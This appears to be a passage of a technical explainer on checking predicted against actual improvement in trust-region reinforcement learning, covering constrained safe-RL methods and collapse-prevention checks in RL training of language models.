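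These experiments are eight years old and used networks with two layers of 64 units. Ilyas and colleagues also mention Ilya Sutskever's claim that many of the stability problems disappear with larger batches. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to today's large training runs, but the experiments still show that an algorithm can keep improving while its surrogate poorly predicts the results of individual steps.

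### Putting the ratio back

*A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and Wen, 2019) introduces STRO, a method that restores the comparison between actual and predicted improvement that TRPO leaves out. STRO runs the new policy, measures its return and divides the actual improvement by the predicted improvement. It uses this ratio to accept or reject the update and to adjust the trust-region radius, which TRPO keeps fixed.

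If measurements are exact and the number of situations and actions is finite, ρ is provably close to or above 1 when the radius is small enough, and the return converges to the best possible value. The proof follows the classical argument for shrinking the radius and uses TRPO's bound on the surrogate's error.

Real measurements are noisy, so the version that they ran uses a modified ratio:

(measured new return − measured old return) / (σ + predicted improvement)

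Here σ is the standard deviation of the total reward across the old policy's episodes. If σ is 500, the predicted improvement is 50 and the measured improvement is 40, the ordinary ρ is 0.8 but the modified ratio is 0.07. If the measured return instead falls by 100, ρ is −2 and the modified ratio is −0.18. Adding σ only to the denominator pulls the ratio towards 0, so the usual thresholds of ¼ and ¾ no longer make sense. Sun and Nocedal's relaxed ratio instead adds a constant to both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards 1.

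Zhao and colleagues therefore set their main threshold to zero in the robot experiments. The ratio's denominator is positive, so its sign depends only on whether the measured return rose. If it did, the method accepts the policy and doubles its radius setting, up to a maximum. If the return fell, the setting shrinks by 20% or 40%, depending on the size of the fall. The predicted improvement has almost no effect on these decisions. Its effect may be even smaller because their formula for estimating the surrogate averages advantages over decisions, while the return sums rewards over an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, this mismatch could make the prediction up to 100 times too small. STRO as tested therefore mostly checks that the return has not fallen, and provides little evidence about whether the surrogate was right.

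When the check passes, it needs no extra data, because a method of this type has to run the new policy anyway to gather data for the next update. After a rejection, STRO collects another 2,048 decisions with the old policy and adds them to the existing batch. The next attempt uses a smaller radius and a better surrogate, which helps whether the problem was an overlong step or noise. After four rejections in a row, the method accepts whichever of the recently rejected policies had the highest measured return. This keeps training from stalling, but the chosen policy's measured return will tend to be too high, for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse.

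Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods on nine simulated robots, with five runs of a million steps each. These are the highest average returns on five of them, with standard deviations:

| Task | PPO | TRPO | STRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,816 ± 798 | 1,406 ± 390 | 2,985 ± 491 |
| Hopper | 2,475 ± 91 | 3,591 ± 107 | 3,463 ± 81 |
| Walker2d | 3,681 ± 794 | 3,935 ± 936 | 5,849 ± 2,063 |
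| Ant | 793 ± 206 | 666 ± 79 | 1,512 ± 101 |
| Humanoid | 679 ± 64 | 627 ± 11 | 784 ± 36 |

STRO had the highest score on six of the nine tasks and tied on another, while TRPO scored highest on the remaining two. STRO also scored higher than both other methods on eight of nine Atari games and tied with PPO on the ninth. A robot task took about 50 minutes with STRO, slightly longer than with the other methods.

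Some of the margins are small compared with the spread between runs, and taking the highest point of each training curve favours methods with noisy curves. But the gains on HalfCheetah and Ant are too large to dismiss. It is less clear that the ratio produced them, because STRO also solves for each step more thoroughly than TRPO does, updates the average action separately from the amount of randomness, and gathers extra data after a rejection. The comparison with PPO and TRPO does not separate the ratio's effect from the effects of these other changes.

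### A better local model of the return

The surrogate fails in the two-room example because it leaves out the product of two changes, which a second-order Taylor model of the return includes. The return is exactly quadratic along the path of that update, so a second-order model with the right curvature would predict the fall of 1.0 and have a ρ of 1 at every step size.

*Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of this kind. To limit computation, it considers only steps that combine the current gradient and the previous step. The model then has two unknowns, and the method needs curvature only along those two directions. The practical version computes ρ in the classical way and, when ρ is too small, adjusts a damping term to reduce the radius.

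Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with ten runs on each. It did better than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on all four, and reached a clearly higher final return on three. They did not compare it with TRPO or PPO, and they tested the whole method rather than the ratio alone. Their convergence proofs assume a fixed radius, so the theory does not cover the use of ρ.

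A second-order model still estimates its slopes and curvatures from the old policy's data. If the data contain no example of the bad action, the model will miss the danger, just as the surrogate does.

### Is the return too noisy to check?

Brandner, Gros and Lucia (2025), in *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*, train controllers for systems such as chemical reactors, and they also use a second-order local model with a trust region. They argue that computing the ratio between predicted and measured improvement is impractical in reinforcement learning because the measured return is too noisy. A good prediction could fail the check repeatedly, and the radius would shrink towards zero for no reason. They instead set the radius to the length of the step that Adam would take, which doesn't require measuring the return.

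They argue this point without testing it, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that the total reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 500, and that an update raises the return by 20, as predicted. If each policy is measured over ten episodes, the difference between them has a standard error of about 224, so ρ, which divides that difference by the predicted 20, has a standard error of about 11. A batch of 2,048 decisions may contain fewer than ten episodes, especially late in training, when the robot has learned to stay upright and episodes last longer. Sun and Nocedal also saw the radius collapse in this way when they used the ordinary ρ on a noisy objective.

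STRO's results do not refute the objection, because the method is largely designed as if the objection were correct. It has a minimum radius, forces an acceptance after repeated failures, and uses a threshold of zero, which hardly depends on the prediction. These features keep the noise from stopping training, but they also make the check very poor at detecting a failing surrogate.

The objection is weaker if a team wants to monitor training rather than control each step, because it can then compare just the first and last policies of a long stretch. Over 100 updates like the one above, the predicted improvements add up to 2,000. Ten episodes with each of the two policies still give a standard error of 224 for the measured improvement, but the standard error of ρ for the whole stretch falls to 0.11.

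Many implementations divide the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, as Ilyas and colleagues describe, and average over decisions instead of summing over an episode. Neither step changes the direction of an update, but both change the scale of the surrogate's value, so they have to be reversed before it can be used to forecast the return.

The team would also have to compare ρ with its value in earlier successful runs of the same task rather than with 1, because noisy gradients can keep ρ far below 1 even when training goes well.

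## Why can real costs rise when the predicted cost stays within its limit?

A policy can often recover the reward it loses to one bad update, but it cannot undo a collision. Engineers who care about such harms often score them separately from the reward by assigning a cost to each harmful event. They then look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost per episode stays under a limit. For a delivery robot, the reward might be the number of parcels delivered, with a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of one collision per 100 episodes.

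### Predicting cost with old data

*Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced CPO, a relative of TRPO that predicts cost as well as reward. CPO chooses the update with the highest reward surrogate, subject to a limit δ on the average KL divergence and a limit on the predicted cost:

J_C(old) + Σₛ d_old(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A_C(s, a) ≤ limit

J_C(old) is the old policy's average cost per episode. A_C is the cost advantage, the extra cost an action leads to compared with the old policy's average behaviour in the same situation. The double sum is the predicted rise in cost. Like the reward surrogate, it uses the old policy's state visits in place of the new policy's.

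Suppose the bad action in the two-room example also has a cost of 1. The old policy never takes it, so that policy's cost is 0. The new policy enters the second room in 90% of episodes and takes the bad action in 20% of its visits, so its real cost is 0.18. The surrogate multiplies that 20% by the old policy's 10% of visits, and predicts a cost of only 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, the update looks safe, but its real cost is more than three times the limit.

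As before, a smaller update moves the policy a fraction t of the way. The predicted cost is then 0.02t, and the real cost is 0.02t + 0.16t².

| Fraction t | Predicted cost | Real cost | Real cost ÷ predicted cost | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0036 | 1.8 | +0.044 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 3 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 9 | −1.00 |

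When a quarter of the update is applied, the return rises and the classical rule for reward accepts the step, even though the real cost is three times the predicted cost. The cost therefore needs a separate check.

As with reward, a surrogate based only on the old policy's data would miss the bad action and so predict no rise in cost. Safety training can make this problem worse, because a policy that has learned to avoid danger collects little data about it.

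*SB-TRPO* (2025) is stricter than CPO and requires the predicted cost to fall at every update. But it uses the same kind of surrogate, so the real cost can still rise.

### What CPO's bound allows

*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that, with exact advantages, the real cost after an update is at most

limit + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The term √(2δ) comes from the KL limit. The term ε_C is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the situation where that size is largest. In the two-room example, it is 0.2, the value in the second room. The horizon, about 1/(1 − γ) steps, appears in the formula twice, as it does in TRPO's bound.

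CPO's experiments used a γ of 0.995 and a δ of 0.01, so the bound allows an excess of about 5,600 times ε_C. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. In some of the tasks, each step in an unsafe area cost 1, so the discounted total could never exceed 200. With a cost limit of 10, the bound is lower than this maximum only if ε_C is below about 0.034. Making the allowed excess 10 times smaller requires a KL limit, δ, that is 100 times smaller. The two-room example has no discounting, so the bound there is infinite.

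### Recovery steps and cost shaping

CPO's designers expected some predictions to fail and added two remedies, the first of which is a recovery step. CPO runs each new policy to collect data, which also measures its real cost. If that cost is so far over the limit that no update within the trust region has an acceptable predicted cost, CPO ignores reward in the next step and only tries to reduce cost. CPO compares the measured cost with the limit, but not with the cost it predicted for that policy, although it has both numbers.

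The second remedy, cost shaping, acts before the robot exceeds the limit. It adds an extra amount to the cost of each step, based on the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network estimates this probability, and CPO retrains it at every update. Keeping the increased cost under the limit leaves a margin for the true cost. Near misses also raise the increased cost, so even data without any accidents can show that the robot is close to danger.

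The experiments used a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In the Gather task, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 bombs per episode. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task tested.

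A rival method that gradually adjusted a penalty on cost had more trouble during training. On Ant-Circle, it roughly met the limit until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, and then the cost rose sharply. Fixed penalties were hard to set. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant's costs were huge, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

In four of the five combinations, the main results show the inflated cost rather than the true one. In a separate test of the true cost, CPO nearly met its limits without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess. The typical error was therefore far smaller than the worst case. But on the more complex robots, one way of estimating cost advantages made the cost gradient much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps as a result. A smaller trust-region radius would not correct this error in the gradient.

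Later results for CPO are mixed. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) tested CPO on eight simulated robot tasks, and the average final cost was at or below the limit on all of them. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested it on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, and the final costs were 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3.

### How often do newer methods break their limits?

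Methods like these tend to settle just below the limit, because staying further below it usually means giving up reward. A small prediction error is then enough to push the real cost over the limit.

Many methods multiply the cost by a penalty weight, which they raise while the cost is over the limit and lower while it is under. The weight takes time to catch up, so the cost swings back and forth. CSPO adds a correction that acts as soon as the surrogate exceeds the limit. The correction is larger where the cost changes more slowly, because the limit is then further away. If the cost is 10 over the limit and its slope is 2, the limit is about 5 units away, but with a slope of 0.5 it is about 20 units away.

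Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks, with five runs on each. Its final cost was below the limit on every task, but during the last 70% of training, the average cost was over the limit in 4% to 35% of epochs, depending on the task. Each epoch was 20,000 decisions, so some of these violations may be noise. Once the cost went over the limit, it took an average of 2 to 8 epochs to return, compared with 5 to 26 for PPO with an ordinary penalty weight. CSPO therefore shortens violations without predicting them any better.

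Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, change what the limit applies to. Their method, Canary, tries to keep the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the limit below a threshold, which they set at 2%. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(cost ≥ limit) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (limit − μ)²)

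To guarantee at most a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, the average cost has to be at least 7 standard deviations below it. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 would be enough.

They trained each method 30 times on each of three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt the cost is battery use, in PointGoal it comes from hazards, and in IcyLake it comes from icy tiles. For this test they adapted CPO to limit the same probability. The table gives averages over the second half of training:

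| Task | Episodes over the limit, CPO | Episodes over the limit, Canary | Runs within 2%, CPO | Runs within 2%, Canary | Reward, CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 203 | 81 |
| PointGoal | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 4.1% | 1.6% | 2 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Canary was much safer than CPO, but it earned about 60% less reward on EcoAnt, two-thirds less on PointGoal and 30% less on IcyLake. Its safety doesn't show that its predictions were accurate. Every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended up breaking the Cantelli constraint, which required the average cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. It was typically 6.1 below on EcoAnt and 5.0 below on PointGoal. The real probability of exceeding the limit still stayed under 2% because Cantelli's inequality allows for distributions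 far worse than the ones that occurred. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to their method, but they ran the experiments without discounting costs, which makes the bound infinite.

### How to check a cost prediction

The usual ratio test can give the wrong answer for costs. In the two-room example, the cost is predicted to rise by 0.02 but actually rises by 0.18, so ρ, the ratio of the actual change to the predicted change, is 9. A rule that accepts any step with a high enough ρ would accept this one and might also enlarge the trust region. Subtracting the predicted cost from the real cost is safer, and here it gives an excess of 0.16. Subtraction also works when the predicted rise is zero and the ratio is undefined.

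The alarm should be one-sided. If an update causes less harm than predicted, the surrogate was inaccurate, but nobody needs to roll the update back. (A sudden drop to zero may still be worth a look, in case the sensor has broken.)

Checking the excess can also give an earlier warning than checking the limit. At a quarter of the two-room update, the real cost is 0.015, which is three times what the surrogate predicted but well under a limit of 0.05. A team that checked only the limit would see no problem and might carry on to the full update. Comparing the real cost with the prediction would detect the error about three times in four, using 500 trial episodes and an alarm at six or more bad actions, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

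Each kind of harm needs its own test. If an update raises a robot's collisions by 0.16 per episode and lowers its speeding violations by 0.2, the total falls even though collisions have increased. Separate tests produce more false alarms. With 20 independent costs and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per cost brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but then each test needs more data to detect the same excess.

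The average cost can also stay within its limit despite rare disasters. A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode has the same average cost as one with a cost of 100 in every hundredth episode and 0 in the rest. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore take the worst single-step cost in each episode and limit its average plus a multiple of its variance.

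A normal distribution gives poor estimates of such risks. With Canary's final averages and standard deviations on EcoAnt, it would imply a chance of around one in a billion of exceeding the limit, but the real rate was about two million times higher.

Estimating the probability of a disaster by counting disasters takes a lot of data. To estimate a 2% probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a team needs 4,900 episodes, and for a 0.1% probability it needs about 100,000. Canary instead uses the mean and variance of the cost, which are easier to estimate when most episodes have some cost. If the cost is almost always zero, the mean and variance are no easier to estimate, because they depend on the same few disasters.

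### Can a team measure harm without causing it?

All of these checks need the real cost, and measuring it usually means running the new policy, which causes harm if the policy is dangerous.

A simulation avoids this, and all the robots in these experiments were simulated. But a simulated cost is still a prediction about the real world, and it leaves out any hazard that the designers did not include. (The same doubt applies to simulated releases of language models.)

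If a language model only writes text, a team can measure harmful answers without showing them to users. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train the model on one set of prompts and test it on another. A separate cost model, trained on human judgements of which answers are more harmful, scores the test answers. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost and returns the new language model only if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

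For example, suppose the average cost on 1,000 test answers is 0.05 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% upper bound is then 0.002 above the limit, so the model fails. With the same average and standard deviation on 2,000 answers, it passes. A new model is thus rejected unless there is enough evidence that its average cost is within the limit, which is sensible when a mistake could hurt someone. But the learned cost is only a proxy for harm, and the guarantee covers only its average.

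When the policy has to act in the real world, a small trial can limit the damage. In the two-room example, a team could plan 20 episodes with the new policy and stop at the second bad action. The trial would detect the problem with the full update about 90% of the time and cause at most two bad actions, whereas a batch of 1,000 episodes would cause about 180. If the real cost were 0.02, as predicted, the trial would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time.

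Small trials are much less useful for assessing the risk of rare and severe accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that an accident happens in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 accident-free episodes. A policy with an accident rate of one in 1,000 would average three accidents over that many episodes.

The remaining option is to estimate the new policy's cost from the old policy's data. Suppose the old policy had taken the bad action in 1% of its visits to the second room, or one episode in 1,000. The new policy does so in 180 episodes per 1,000, so the team can count each such episode 180 times. On average this gives the right cost of 0.18, because the weighting also corrects for the new policy's more frequent visits to the room. But about 37% of batches of 1,000 episodes would contain no bad action and so give an estimate of zero.

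*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) handles such errors by adding a one-sided confidence margin for sampling error and a second margin for the mismatch between the data and the situations the policy meets. Its guarantee assumes that the second margin is large enough. In the two-room example, a margin would have to be at least 0.16, eight times the predicted cost, to cover the change in visits.

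Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, restrict the new policy instead. They cap how many times more likely it can be than a known safe policy to take any given action, and use the safe policy's data to choose the cap. They accept a cap only if it and every stricter cap they evaluate look safe, with an allowance for error, because simply picking the loosest cap that looks safe would be subject to the optimiser's curse. Under their assumptions, including that the world keeps responding to actions as before, the expected harm stays within the user's chosen tolerance, even for a policy that nobody has run.

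If we treat each two-room episode as a single action, the method works very well. The old policy takes the bad action with probability zero, and any multiple of that probability is also zero, so the new policy can't take it either. The new policy can still enter the second room more often. But the cap also blocks every harmless action that the old policy never takes. A team that wants to add such actions still has to try them somewhere, and a small trial with a stopping rule is probably the best place to start.

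## Can checking updates prevent collapse when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

AI developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. These training runs sometimes collapse, meaning that the success rate rises for hundreds of updates and then falls sharply, occasionally to zero. Several kinds of check have prevented this in experiments on fairly small language models, but none compares predicted with actual improvement the way a trust-region method does.

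A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average return is the success rate.

Most of the experiments below build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

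### Why the surrogate is fragile

One reason is the length of the answers. In the two-room example, the surrogate left out the product of two changes, the increase in visits to a room and the worse behaviour there. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the surrogate's exact error for language models. The leading terms are products of this kind, one for each pair of tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens has 4,950 of them and one of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million.

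The samples may also be stale, because engineers often save time by making several updates from one batch of answers or by generating answers with old weights while training continues. In one run in *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the text generator received new weights after every update, and the benchmark score stayed near 0.30. In an otherwise identical run, it received them after every eighth update, and the score peaked near 0.34, then fell to about 0.14.

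The third reason is specific to how people train language models. One program generates the answers quickly, and a separate one computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them up in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This is called training-inference mismatch. As a result, there are two policies, a generating policy that writes the answers and a training policy that the optimiser adjusts.

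*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the generating program gave the highest probability to "that", while the training program gave it to a colon and a line break. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the token goes through.

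Zhong and colleagues tested whether mismatch alone can cause a collapse by building a generator whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. They made only one update per batch, so the samples were never stale. With an ordinary generator, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255. With the matched generator, it kept rising and reached 0.753. The matched generator is somewhat slower, and they present it as a diagnostic tool.

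Mismatch between the training and inference policies undermines the classical remedy of taking a shorter step. In trust-region theory, the local model becomes accurate once the step is short enough, but these two policies differ even if the update is zero. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) found that the numerical difference between the training and inference programs stays roughly constant during training, whereas the effect of stale weights feeds back into later updates. Shorter steps would reduce only the effect of stale weights.

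### Error bounds and the length of the answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how little the classical guarantees say about long answers. Let T be the number of tokens, and δ the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any token. The classical bound on the surrogate's error is then

|error| ≤ T(T − 1)δ

If δ is 0.0001, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. The success rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound for 4,096 tokens is useless.

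The square comes from adding up the worst case at each position. By token t, the policies could have diverged at any of the t − 1 earlier tokens, so the worst-case shift in the classical argument is proportional to t − 1. Adding these shifts over all T tokens gives a total proportional to T².

Li and colleagues found tighter bounds on the shift in situations. One adds up the KL divergences from token to token and limits the shift to the square root of half their sum. This bound grows only with √(t − 1), so the bound on the total grows with T^1.5. Another uses the KL divergence of the whole answer to limit the shift at every position. If that divergence is fixed, the bound on the total grows only in proportion to T.

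| Bound | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Shift limited position by position | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Shift limited by the whole answer's divergence | T | 8.2 |

(The last row assumes a divergence of 0.01 for the whole answer.)

With direct measurements of how much probability moves, the best bound in their example falls to 4.1. They call the new guarantees "non-vacuous", but an update is guaranteed to help only if its predicted improvement exceeds the bound, and no real improvement can exceed 1. To guarantee that an update with a predicted improvement of 0.01 helps, the divergences in the last row would have to be about 800 times smaller, which rounding differences alone might make impossible.

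### Limiting the distance

Trust Region Masking, which Li and colleagues propose, computes the KL divergence between the generating and training policies at every token of every sampled answer. If the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, the method excludes the whole answer from the gradient. Removing only that token would change the gradient but leave the two policies just as far apart.

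The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every situation the policy could reach, but the method can check only sampled situations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking removes nothing if the condition holds everywhere, and that otherwise the bound does not apply. They recommend monitoring the share of answers that pass and treating a share below 70% as a warning.

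In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, masking kept training stable, while PPO's clipping made the instability worse. The threshold for a single token was 0.05, 500 times the δ in the example above, so the guarantee cannot explain this success. Masking more likely helped by removing the most unreliable gradients. It also rejects long answers more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the method rejects about 1% of 100-token answers but 34% of 4,096-token answers.

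Qi and colleagues argue that PPO is bad at measuring how far a policy has moved. PPO clips according to the ratio of new to old probability, so it blocks further increases for a rare token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 loses 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the usual limits. Their method, DPPO, instead measures how much probability has moved, and ignores a token if the policy has already moved too far and the update would push it farther.

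They tested several methods by training a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should end up solving nearly 100% of them. Methods without a distance limit collapsed, even with a very small step size. At most 0.5% of the token updates caused most of the instability. In these updates, the probability of a token in a wrong answer fell by more than 0.5, and blocking them was enough to stabilise training.

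For anyone designing a check, the most useful finding by Qi and colleagues is that the new training policy's distance should be measured from the policy that generated the answers. Many programs instead measure it from the old training policy, whose probabilities they recompute, and Qi and colleagues found that this led to collapse. A stable version of DPPO also collapsed when they changed only the starting point to the recomputed old policy.

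Zhong and colleagues found that the recomputed distance can be misleading. In one run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 updates, while the KL divergence between the old and new training policies stayed nearly flat. In another run, the divergence from the generating policy rose noticeably as the reward fell.

Yang and colleagues adjust PPO's clipping range for stale samples by narrowing it for the 10% of tokens in each batch where the two policies disagree most. A token with twice the disagreement needed to enter that group gets a fifth of the usual range on the side where the policies are already moving apart. Their best version also made the training program reuse the generator's choice of subnetworks. It scored 35.8% on a mathematics benchmark with new weights sent after every update, and 34.8% with weights sent after every eighth update.

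These methods are closer to TRPO's fixed KL limit than to the classical ratio test. They control how far the policy moves but don't measure whether the success rate rose, so an update can stay within every limit and still make the answers worse.

### Does the generating policy improve too?

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, start from the fact that users only ever see the generating policy. They write π for the training policy, μ for the generating policy and J for the success rate, and split the improvement from update k into three terms:

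J(μₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ) = [J(μₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ₊₁)] + [J(πₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ)] + [J(πₖ) − J(μₖ)]

The middle term is the improvement in the training policy. The first and last terms are the differences between the training and generating policies after and before the update, respectively. Ordinary GRPO optimizes only the middle term, so the training policy can improve while the generating policy gets worse.

MIPU (monotonic inference policy update) has two steps. The first covers the last two terms, which add up to J(πₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ). Because the generating policy wrote the answers, this step corrects the surrogate by weighting each token by its probability under the old training policy divided by its probability under the generating policy. The weight is capped at 2.

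The second step checks the remaining term. MIPU copies the new weights to the generator, which answers a fresh set of validation prompts. For each answer, the method computes w, the typical ratio of the training policy's token probabilities to the generating policy's. It then estimates the first term as

T̂ = −average of (w × advantage)

Suppose half of the answers are correct, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. If w is 1.01 for the correct answers and 0.99 for the wrong ones, T̂ is −0.01. The negative value means the training policy makes the correct answers more likely than the generating policy does, so some of the gain may not have carried over to the generating policy.

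MIPU accepts the update if T̂ ≥ −c, where c is a small tolerance. Otherwise it rolls back the update, restoring the previous weights and the optimiser's internal state. For the 4-billion-parameter model, c started at 0.001 and fell to zero over the first 100 steps.

Such a small tolerance is workable because both policies are scored on the same answers, as in the paired trials discussed earlier. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so only the variation in w contributes noise. If w typically varies by 0.01, 512 answers give T̂ a standard error of about 0.0004. But w is averaged over each answer's length, so T̂ is not in units of success rate, and Liang and colleagues describe it as a proxy rather than an exact estimate.

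The check also differs from ρ in what it compares. Suppose the old generating policy succeeds 60% of the time:

- If both new policies succeed 40% of the time, the first term is zero. The check can accept the update even though the success rate has fallen by 20 points.
- If the new training policy succeeds 65% of the time and the new generating policy 63%, the first term is −2 points. The check may reject the update even though the success rate has risen by 3 points. If the predicted improvement was 5 points, ρ would be 0.6 and a classical trust-region method would accept it.

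### What the MIPU experiments found

Liang and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems. They made the generator use 8-bit numbers, which makes generation cheaper but increases the mismatch. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for the larger model:

| Method | Average score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 64.42% |
| Halving the step size at regular intervals | 65.66% |
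| MIPU's first step alone | 65.36% |
| MIPU's check alone | 62.81% |
| Full MIPU | 66.71% |

On the smaller model, MIPU scored 53.97% and the baseline 50.86%. On both models, the baseline and the step-size schedule became unstable later in training, while MIPU stayed stable until the end.

Training with the check alone avoided collapse but scored lower than the baseline. Most of the difference came from one small benchmark, where the score fell from 82.5% to 75.0%. Liang and colleagues explain that the check can only filter out bad updates, so training makes little progress if the surrogate rarely produces useful ones.

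Rejecting updates also slows training, which might have prevented the collapse by itself. To test this, the experiment included a control run that rejected updates at random. Over the period compared, the control rejected 67.0% of updates, while the run with the check rejected 53.5%. The control made fewer changes to the policy but still collapsed, whereas the run with the check stayed stable. This is the best evidence in these papers that a check on individual updates can identify the harmful ones.

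When the threshold was too strict, the method rejected many useful early updates, and after about 280 steps it was stuck rolling back.

The evidence is still narrow. Both models are small by current standards, the tasks were all mathematical, and Liang and colleagues chose the generator's precision to produce a large mismatch. They do not report the spread across repeated runs, and they say the method has no formal guarantee of improvement. Each update also needs an extra batch of answers.

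Researchers also disagree about the first step. Liang and colleagues found that capping the weights gave the most stable training of the three versions they tried, but Qi and colleagues found that capping similar weights made training collapse sooner. The two teams used different models and levels of precision, which may explain the difference.

### Comparing the new policy with recent ones

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, use success rates directly. Their method, PIPO, needs no extra answers, because each new batch that the policy generates for training also shows how well it is doing. PIPO compares the batch's average reward with the averages of the previous K batches, where K is usually 8:

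ξ = (new average − historical average) / historical standard deviation

PIPO then makes a second update from the previous batch, multiplying each advantage by a feedback factor. The factor is ξ if ξ is positive and 0.1ξ if it is negative. A positive factor reinforces the previous update, and a negative one partly reverses it.

For example, suppose the historical average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.02. If the new batch averages 0.43, ξ is 1.5, and PIPO reinforces the last update. If it averages 0.37, the factor is −0.15, so PIPO pushes slightly in the opposite direction.

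Unlike ρ, ξ does not include a predicted improvement. It also compares the new policy with an average of older ones, so steady progress can hide a harmful update. Suppose the last eight average success rates rose evenly from 0.40 to 0.47 and the next is 0.45. The success rate has just fallen by 0.02, but the historical average is 0.435, so ξ is about 0.6 and PIPO reinforces the harmful update.

Even so, PIPO raised average scores when Wang, Li and colleagues added it to PPO, GRPO and two relatives of GRPO. The table shows results for mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, and for programming and tool use with a 4-billion-parameter model:

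| Base method | Mathematics | Programming | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.1 → 48.8 | 45.4 → 47.0 | 81.4 → 83.5 |
| GRPO | 48.0 → 48.9 | 45.8 → 46.9 | 77.9 → 79.7 |
| GSPO | 48.7 → 51.5 | 45.7 → 46.4 | 78.3 → 79.1 |
| DAPO | 52.6 → 54.8 | 47.2 → 48.8 | 79.9 → 81.9 |

The gains are modest but appear in every combination. Some of them may come from the extra training on each batch rather than the feedback.

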